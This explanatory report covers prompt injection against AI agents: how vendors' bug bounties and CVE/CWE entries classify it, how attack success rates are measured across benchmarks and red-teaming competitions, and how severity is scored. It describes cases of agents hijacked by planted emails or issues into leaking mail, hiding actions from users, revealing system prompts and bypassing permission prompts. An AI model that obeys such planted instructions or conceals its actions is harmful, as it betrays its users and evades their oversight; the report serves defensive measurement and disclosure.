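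These duties overlap. In the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the model could have ignored the planted issue, the server could have withheld text written by outsiders, and the user could have supplied a token limited to a single repository. Any one of these would have prevented the leak, so no party can excuse itself by blaming the others. With EchoLeak, Microsoft ran the whole service and could fix it without any action by customers, so dividing the responsibility was mostly an internal matter. Vendors and vulnerability databases apply their own rules to such cases, and those rules don't necessarily reflect what caused the attack.

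How the parties divide the work also depends on what they tell one another. Meta SecAlign looked almost immune to fixed attacks but often failed against attackers who could adapt. A developer who saw only the results for fixed attacks might reasonably give the model access to a mailbox without further checks. If a laboratory publishes only such results, it bears some responsibility for that decision, even though the developer made it.

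## Which attacks through tools do vendors and vulnerability databases accept?

A researcher who finds an attack on an agent usually reports it privately to the company behind the product. If the company accepts the report, it may fix the fault and pay a reward. The fault may also get a public identifier, which lets other people count it. A report can lead to one of these outcomes without the others. Anthropic pays $100 for some reports that lead only to a new warning in its documentation, and Microsoft may publicly credit a researcher whose report earns no reward but leads to a fix. EchoLeak has a public identifier even though customers didn't have to install a fix.

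A rejected report usually brings none of this, but the researcher can still publish it. Many accepted reports stay private too. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that reports submitted to its main reward programme from 1 December 2026 will automatically become public 30 days after the fix if they earn at least $10,000. The announcement doesn't mention Google's separate AI programme.

### What the bounty programmes pay for

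Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the program's definition of its most serious category, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the other categories. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Copilot when researchers test it with a personal account. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing security bounty. Anthropic's main programme covers its infrastructure and code.

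The table applies these rules to a jailbreak, which gets a model past its restrictions, and to two kinds of injection.

| Programme and date of rules | Jailbreak that yields only text | Injection that discloses data | Injection that triggers an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Excluded; users report it through the product | Accepted if sensitive information leaks without the user's approval | Accepted if it changes "the victim's account or data with a clear security impact" |
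| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Excluded as a content issue | Accepted if it has a "security impact on users other than the attacker" | Accepted on the same condition |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | Accepted if the attack can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" | Accepted on the same condition, if the action is harmful |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Excluded, with other "model content and responses" | Not named | Not named, but bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt counts |

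Press accounts of Google's rules appear to conflict, but they are consistent if Google excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that harm someone. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while heise online's *Google* describes qualifying injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives the example of an indirect injection that makes a Google Home device unlock a door.

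A year earlier, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* had given three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be impossible. Only the first reason distinguishes jailbreaks from injections. An attacker can also reword a planted email endlessly, but Google accepts injections when they harm a victim.

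However, vendors don't accept every attack that harms a victim. In a 2024 edition of the severity classification it uses to sort AI reports, Microsoft treated an injection that only influenced the output as a "content-related issue". A planted email that made a mail assistant give its user a false summary would therefore not count as a vulnerability, even if the user acted on the summary and lost money, but it would count if it made the assistant forward the inbox. Google's programme includes persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, so planting instructions in an assistant's memory could qualify before the assistant had taken any harmful action.

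OpenAI also requires a third-party injection to work at least 50% of the time, which helps the staff who check reports. When Google's reviewers couldn't reproduce a problem, they didn't know whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred once in a hundred attempts. But the threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. An attacker who sent an injection that works one time in ten to 1,000 similar mailboxes could expect to compromise about 100 of them.

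The reward can depend on how the company classifies the attack. For flagship products, Google offers up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for leaking sensitive data, before any bonuses. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for code injection and $12,000 for information disclosure, but only $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which included prompt injection in its 2024 classification. A report that fits several categories earns the highest of their awards. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to emphasise that data was stolen rather than that the model was manipulated.

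Anthropic's rules are less clear, because an injection that leaks data could count as either a fault in the product's code or a problem with the model's responses. Claude Code, its coding agent, is a clearer case because the permission prompt is part of the application. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that it was already working on a general fix for ways around that prompt and would probably close new reports as duplicates, so a closed report may still describe a real flaw.

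Some jailbreaks that produce only text can earn bounties through other programs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards universal jailbreaks, which reliably produce forbidden answers to many different requests, to test Anthropic's safeguards.

### Expected behaviour or vulnerability?

Security researcher John Russell reported four problems in Copilot to Microsoft. According to the security blog HackingPassion, he used prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, got around a restriction on file uploads, and ran commands in Copilot's sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from other systems. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

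According to the company TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or additional privileges. TecnetOne reports that Russell considers any way for users to manipulate an AI system beyond its intended limits a security concern.

Microsoft's decision is consistent with its bounty rules, which exclude attempts to reveal the system prompt and injections that affect only the attacker. TecnetOne also cites OWASP's point that attackers can work out an assistant's rules from its answers without seeing the system prompt, which makes the prompt a poor place to keep secrets.

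The case for Russell is stronger for file uploads and commands. Bypassing a restriction that has a security purpose deserves attention even before anyone has been harmed. For example, a planted document might trigger the same commands in another user's session. Neither account describes such an attack, though, so the evidence better supports investigating the problem than calling it a proven risk to other users.

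Microsoft treated Reprompt, another Copilot attack, differently, patching it about a week after Russell's disclosure. HackingPassion describes how a victim's single click let an attacker extract information such as recent files and conversation history. The important difference was the victim, since running commands in a sandbox also reaches the action-execution stage.

Vendors also reject some reports because they hold the user or developer responsible. In Claude Code's auto-accept mode, the agent can edit any file in its working folder without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched the mode on responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability. The user agreed to let the agent edit files without approval, but may not have expected a stranger's planted text to direct the edits.

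A Microsoft bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, similarly excluded vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". Under these rules, a company that built its own mail assistant in Copilot and gave it an unnecessary forwarding tool would probably be responsible for the resulting leak. OWASP would call the same fault excessive agency, whoever had to fix it.

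### Identifiers for products and versions

A vulnerability's public identifier usually comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program. Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE numbers. Many are software companies that cover their own products, so the company that receives a report often also decides whether the flaw gets a number. A researcher who disagrees can dispute that decision within the programme.

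The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unstated one. An assistant that forwards private mail to a stranger could have a vulnerability even if its code contains no errors, because its users reasonably expect it not to do that. A false summary could also count as a loss of integrity. The definition is therefore broader than some bounty rules, but someone still has to identify the affected product and decide what it was supposed to prevent.

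This works well for CVE-2026-48529, the flaw in the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server, because it affected a known range of versions and users could install a corrected one. It is harder to apply to the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated on the same server, because there was no obviously faulty version to replace.

All language models tend to treat data as instructions. A single CVE number for this tendency would cover almost every agent and might stay open indefinitely, while separate numbers for each product would produce thousands of nearly identical entries. A company can also change the model behind a hosted service without releasing a new version for customers to install.

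A single CVE number can cover a flaw shared by many products, such as POODLE (CVE-2014-3566), a design flaw in the old encryption protocol SSL 3.0. Administrators could switch SSL 3.0 off and use a newer protocol, but developers can't switch off a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions and still use the model in the same way. A CVE number is more useful for a specific flaw in the software around the model, such as an application that automatically loads images from any address, because users can learn which product needs a fix.

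### Weaknesses in prompts and outputs

CVE numbers identify particular vulnerabilities, while MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that cause them. Two entries added in 2024 deal directly with generative AI:

- **CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting".** The product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.
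- **CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output".** The product uses a generative model whose behaviour it can't directly control, and doesn't adequately check the output against its security, content or privacy policies.

In the mail attack, CWE-1427 applies when the application adds the planted message to the context, and CWE-1426 applies when the application runs the forwarding call without an adequate check. Both entries describe a fault in the product that uses the model, which supports the view that the application is responsible.

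The word "neutralization" suggests a more complete remedy than developers have. It normally means making special characters harmless, and David C's argument implies that language models have no reliable equivalent. Classifying the attack under CWE-1427 describes what went wrong, but doesn't show that better prompt construction would have prevented it.

CWE-1426 is also broad. Because it mentions policies, it could cover a report sent to the wrong recipient, which doesn't fit OWASP's narrower idea of improper output handling. MITRE cautions against using the entry automatically for prompt injection, because such an attack can exploit several weaknesses. Older entries may describe some of them better, including CWE-441 (the confused deputy), CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) and CWE-506 (malicious code embedded in a product, such as a mail tool that secretly copies every message).

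### Sorting reports

Some bounty rules seem to settle whether a vulnerability belongs to the model or the application. 0DIN's bounty covers many companies' AI systems, and its *Program Scope* lists prompt injections that cause unauthorised actions under applications and jailbreaks that affect only output under models. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI.

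However, these rules mostly sort attacks by their effects. Suppose the same model obeys the same planted email in two mail assistants, but one assistant blocks the forwarding call. Only the other assistant produces a leak that can be reported. Whether a report is accepted therefore doesn't show whether the model or the application caused the attack.

A researcher whom Microsoft refers to OpenAI could also find that neither company's public programme pays for the report, because OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Both companies might still work on the problem. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google prefers to receive reports of content problems through product feedback because this feedback includes the model version and context, which its safety teams need for "model-wide safety training". That training could also make the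 model less likely to obey instructions in a planted email, even though Google handles a resulting data leak through its bounty.

Google can also pay for a report without first deciding whether it describes a security vulnerability or an abuse risk. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI abuse before Google's new AI programme, distinguished a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a feature and needs protections around it. The AI programme lists rewards for both in one table, and a single panel chooses the highest that applies. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly accepts serious risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

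The need to limit reviewers' work probably explains much of the rest. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and most were invalid. The freeze doesn't apply to the AI programme, but reviewers there have an added difficulty because a genuine attack may work only occasionally.

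Reviewers also need something the company can repair. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers reports that identify a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a missing approval check easily meets the second requirement, but a report about a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions may not, even when the harm is just as serious, because the researcher may have no specific repair to propose.

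## How is attack success measured when the outcome is an action?

OpenAI's bounty accepts a third-party injection only if it works at least half the time, which requires a definition of "works". A tester can judge an attack on a chatbot by reading the answer. An attack on an agent can deceive the model and still fail because of the application's checks, the mail service or the agent's own mistakes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated success condition, and changing that condition can change the rate severalfold for the same agent.

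### Four success conditions

For the attack that forwards private mail, a tester could count success at any of four points:

1. **Accepted:** the model's output adopts the planted instruction, for instance by announcing that it will forward the mail.
2. **Written:** the model writes a forwarding call with the attacker's address.
3. **Run:** the application executes the call.
4. **Achieved:** the attacker receives the private mail.

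Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts, with these invented results:

| Condition | Attempts that meet it | Attack success rate | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 60% | – |
| Written | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| Run | 30 | 30% | 67% |
| Achieved | 24 | 24% | 80% |

The last rate is the product of the steps before it:

$$0.60 \times 0.75 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 \approx 0.24.$$

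A company could truthfully report any of the four rates. The 45% rate is the most useful for comparing models, because the later rates also depend on the application and the mail service. The drop from 45% to 30% measures the effect of the application's checks, and the 24% rate comes closest to measuring what the user stands to lose.

A model that warns its user about a message asking it to forward mail has repeated the instruction without accepting it. A test for acceptance that only searched the output for the attacker's words would count this good response as a successful attack.

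Some attacks also succeed without meeting every condition. EchoLeak leaked data without a mail-sending call, and a planted email that asks for a false summary succeeds as soon as the user believes the summary. The tester therefore has to define the attacker's goal before counting successes.

The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. If the assistant never opened 20 of the 100 emails, the same 24 thefts are 30% of the attacks that reached the model.

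### Checking what changed in the environment

Later tests have borrowed much from two 2024 benchmarks that are now mostly of historical interest. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, gives a model one tool return that already contains the attack and examines the response. It can show that a model would write a harmful call, but not that the call would have achieved anything. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that it also doesn't test whether the agent can plan its own work.

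In AgentDojo, the agent chooses its tools and carries out a whole task. The benchmark stores each simulated inbox, calendar or bank account as data that the tools can read and change. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and a short program for each goal checks the data afterwards. If the goal is to send a security code to an attacker, for example, the program can check whether the agent sent that email. This tests the "achieved" condition, at least within the simulation.

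Debenedetti and colleagues report three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Utility under attack measures damage that the targeted rate does not. If a planted email makes the assistant abandon its work, the user gets no summary, even if the attacker gains nothing. Most models in the 2024 tests lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

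Counting an attack as successful only when it achieves its whole goal can hide partial harm. One of AgentDojo's attacks tries to make a travel agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, but the agent often did one of the two. The benchmark records these runs as failed attacks, although the user would have an unwanted booking or a privacy breach.

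The choice of test cases also affects the success rate. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. A simple defence, in which the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted data, reduced the overall success rate to 7.5%. It worked well partly because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The defence would have scored worse on a benchmark with more such cases.

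Scores have since fallen. In 2024 the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by name, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 25% for the best agents. In 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a multi-agent version, in which attacks on the two strongest models succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases, even without CaMeL. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but AgentDojo's fixed attacks evidently no longer distinguish the strongest models.

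### When the agent is too weak to finish the attack

An agent can accept an attacker's instruction and then fail to carry it out. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that browse the web, measures both parts. It runs working copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can only post as an ordinary user, but the goals are serious, such as deleting a project or gaining access to it. One rate counts how often the agent began to follow the planted instructions, and a stricter one counts how often it achieved the attacker's goal. These are some of the results, each from 84 cases:

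| Agent | Began to follow the attack | Achieved the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 6% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 1% | 82% |

No attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded under the stricter condition, but it started on the attacker's work in more than half the cases. The agents often got lost after a few steps, clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The user tasks were deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post, so the last column is weak evidence of whether an agent could complete the attacker's longer tasks. The tested agents completed at most 21% of a harder set of ordinary web tasks.

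Other researchers can easily lose this distinction when they cite the results. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's "attack success rates" as between 16% and 86%. That range describes how often agents began to follow the attack, but a reader could easily take it to mean that attackers achieved their goals up to 86% of the time.

Weakness of this kind is poor protection because it disappears as agents improve. Let $b$ be the chance that an agent begins to follow the attack and $c$ the chance that it then completes the attacker's goal, so that

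$$S = b \times c.$$

For GPT-4o-mini, $b$ is 0.54 and $c$ is zero. If a successor were half as easy to mislead but finished half of the attacks it began, $S$, the stricter rate, would rise from zero to about 13% even though the model had become better at resisting injection. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, finding that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

A tester can check whether an agent is capable of carrying out the attacker's goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request in a safe environment. If the agent can't do it then, its failure to do it for an attacker is no evidence of security.

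The same problem arises when the user is the attacker. *AgentHarm*, a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, contains 110 openly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. To score highly, a jailbroken agent must agree to the request and still be competent enough to complete a task with several steps. The public leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, therefore lists an overall harm score, a refusal rate and a separate harm score for the tasks that the agent didn't refuse.

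If refused tasks score zero, the overall score is

$$H = (1 - R) \times N,$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate and $N$ is the score on the remaining tasks. An agent that refuses 60% of requests and scores 0.75 on the rest has an overall score of 0.30. So does an agent that refuses nothing but is so clumsy that it averages 0.30. Better tools or a stronger model could make the second agent much more dangerous, while the first would still refuse most requests.

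AgentHarm's results can't stand in for injection rates, because a model that refuses openly criminal requests may still forward private mail for a stranger.

### Attackers who try again

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much a fixed attack can understate the danger. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted the benchmark's standard attacks unusually well. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest standard attack had succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one.

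The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they weren't designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application. The model was the same in both tests, so most of the gap between 11% and 81% came from the effort put into the attack.

CAISI then examined five attacker goals more closely. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

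That rise is smaller than a simple calculation would predict. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the invented example, an attacker with a 24% chance of success per attempt would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 94% chance in ten. With $p = 0.57$ per attempt, success within 25 attempts would be practically certain.

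The calculation goes wrong because an average hides differences between targets. If four of CAISI's five goals succeeded eventually and the fifth never did, the average after 25 attempts would be exactly 80%. More generally, if target $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ and the average of these is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \leq 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

The two sides are equal for $k > 1$ only if every target is equally vulnerable. In the extreme case, every attempt succeeds against 24 of 100 mailboxes and no attempt succeeds against the other 76. The attacker then compromises 24% of the mailboxes whether it makes one attempt on each or a thousand.

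Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that used "very strong" attacks.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five attacker goals | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
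| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that attempts are independent can also make attackers look weaker than they are, because they can reuse a text that works and improve the next attempt if they see why one failed. CAISI repeated the same attacks, whereas other tests let the attacker revise the text between attempts, so "25 attempts" can describe very different amounts of effort.

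Assuming that outcomes are independent is most misleading when an attacker targets many users at once. Suppose someone sends the same email to 1,000 mail assistants, each with a 1% chance of obeying it. If the outcomes are independent, about ten mailboxes leak, and a much larger number is very unlikely. But the assistants may all run the same model. If the email works either on all of them or on none, the attack success rate is still 1%, but there is a 99% chance that no mailbox leaks and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

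### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan later hosted a public competition to find such attacks, and worked with CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies to analyse the data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

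The agents used ordinary tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and also hide it from the user in the final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This test is stricter than all four conditions for the mail assistant, where a theft counts as a success whether or not the user notices.

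Requiring the agent's answer to meet certain conditions, in addition to the harmful action, greatly lowers the measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in only 24% of the attempts in which it took the action, so with a success rate of 0.5%, it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. The higher rates, which count the action alone, are the better measure of how often these agents did something harmful.

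Counting every attempt also lowers the rate. Participants could try an attack and ask for an official judgement only if the agent's response looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the competition. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judgement would have given 12.8%.

Results for one model can therefore vary enormously with the question. All of these figures describe Claude Opus 4.5:

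| What the rate measures | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the competition that succeeded | Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% |
| Attacks already proven on at least one model that worked on this one | Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5% |
| Single attempts with a very strong attack | The Decoder | 4.7% |
| Success within 10 such attempts | The Decoder | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which somebody succeeded at least once | Dziemian and colleagues | 35% |
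| Success within 100 such attempts | The Decoder | 63% |

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants had the unusual advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for. That information helped participants, but the rates also average over beginners, experiments and abandoned ideas, which lowers them. An attacker with a proven text can do far better than the average participant. When the researchers reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models against those same models, at least half worked again.

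An attack text that succeeds once can also work on other models and in other scenarios. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas attacks that had beaten only weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One participant's template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When thousands of attempts reuse a few good ideas, they can't be counted as independent tests.

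The competition gave little support to the earlier finding that more capable models are easier to attack. Among the 13 models, those that scored higher on difficult science questions had slightly lower attack success rates, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The developer mattered more, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Some companies whose models were tested also sponsored the event and helped design its scenarios, although participants saw the models only under random names.

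According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round to keep the test from becoming stale. Changing the scenarios makes trends hard to interpret, because a lower attack success rate could mean better models or harder scenarios.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

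Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a language model to judge outcomes in AgentDojo because an injection that hijacks the agent might also persuade a model judge that nothing had happened. A program that checks whether a particular email was sent is not vulnerable to this.

A program that checks for attack success detects only the outcomes its author anticipated. If it looks for private mail sent to one address, it will miss an agent that posts the same mail on a public page. A check on the tool call also doesn't show whether the mail arrived. A language model can assess things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether an answer misleads the user.

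Several tests therefore use both a program and a language model. In WASP, a language model decides whether the agent has begun to follow the attack, and a program decides whether the attacker's goal was met. In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program first compared the agent's actions with the target action, and then a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. An answer had to score above 7 on each. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data, so a slightly different threshold might have produced noticeably different success rates. Two other scenarios used only the language model.

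The tools themselves can be more or less real:

| Type of tool | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A language model invents the tool's response | Some of the competition's scenarios | The response may be unrealistic, or the attack may influence the invented response |
| A program changes stored data | AgentDojo | No outside service can reject the action or react to it |
| Real software in an isolated environment | WASP's websites; a Linux computer that CAISI added to AgentDojo | Other defences and connections in a company's own systems |
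| The finished product | A Gray Swan bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them | The tester may be unable to inspect what happened inside |

More realistic tools can lower the measured success rate, because a real mail service might bounce a message that a simulated one would accept. But a real computer can also make a successful attack more serious. CAISI gave its agent command-line access and planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. If the agent obeys, the attacker can run any code on that computer and no longer needs to deceive the model.

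Realistic tests are expensive and harder to repeat, which is partly why so many published rates come from simulations. MCP Security Bench is an exception because its tools actually ran. A simulation may be enough for a developer choosing between models, who needs to know whether the model writes the harmful call. But a company about to connect an agent to its own mail needs to test the actual application.

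### Results in the system cards of 2026

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards have been the most detailed. In February 2026, it tested tool use, coding, computer use and browsing separately, with adaptive attackers in all but the tool-use tests.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why that division matters, since an average over coding and computer use would describe neither. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

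By July, attack success rates were much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks against Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to injection as Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety.

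Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, the data would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to the $p$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05,$$

which is about 2.3%. Real attackers also don't choose from a random sample. They look for the scenarios that the testers overlooked, as CAISI did when it raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

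Comparisons between companies are harder still, because their documents answer different questions. VentureBeat compared four of them:

| Developer and model | Injection tests | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | 1, 10 and 100 on an outside benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services, using known attacks | A single score |
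| Google, Gemini 3 series | None published | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | None |

This comparison makes companies that disclose more look worse. A company that reports results after 200 attempts will publish alarming figures, while one that tests known attacks once may publish a reassuring score for an equally vulnerable model. OpenAI's single score, for instance, doesn't measure how GPT-5.5 would fare against someone who keeps revising the attack, and Gemini has no published injection result to compare.

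## How is the severity of an agent vulnerability scored?

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, not how much damage it does. Security teams use severity scores to compare the damage that different flaws could cause. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. OWASP has extended CVSS for agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), while Microsoft sorts AI flaws into categories without calculating a numerical score.

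### What CVSS version 4 can express

A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score reflects characteristics of a flaw that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across deployments of the product.

To score a vulnerability under CVSS v4.0, an assessor chooses values for eleven metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, and six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any "subsequent" systems the attack reaches. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the possible combinations fall into 270 groups, which experts compared and ranked. A calculator finds the group's score and adjusts it slightly for the exact combination.

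Some facts about an agent fit these metrics well, but others have no effect on the score.

| Fact about the mail assistant | How CVSS version 4 treats it |
|---|---|
| Anyone can send it an email | "Privileges required" is none |
| The user must do something before the attack works | "User interaction" is passive or active |
| The attack spreads to other systems | Separate metrics for subsequent systems |
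| It can send mail without approval | No metric for autonomy |
| The attack works in one run out of ten | No metric for the success rate; "attack complexity" is only low or high |
| Its owner adds a new tool next month | Someone has to score it again |
| It can reach one mailbox or a thousand | Optional "value density" metric, which doesn't change the score |
| The damage is permanent | Optional "recovery" metric, which doesn't change the score |

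"Privileges required" refers to the attacker's access, not the agent's. The agent's permissions affect the score only through the harm they make possible.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the distinction between passive and active user interaction among its new features, and this distinction is useful for agents. A user who asks for a summary of the whole inbox interacts passively with the planted email, while one who selects that email or approves a forwarding request interacts actively. An approval step can lower the score only if the attack didn't already need active interaction.

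It's less clear where the vulnerable system ends. One assessor might treat the assistant and the mailbox as a single system, while another might treat the mailbox as a subsequent system, so they could give the same attack different scores.

### How AIVSS adjusts the score for agents

OWASP's system starts from the idea that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. For example, OWASP considers an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0 serious in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

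*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) gives 19 March as the release date of version 0.8. The security company Spektion describes that version as early-stage and says it was still current in mid-2026.

The assessor first gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always involved | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
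| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for retrieval and questions | Natural language directs planning and tool use |
| Context | Uses no information about its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
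| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs or unexplained reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes of identity | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' systems as it runs |
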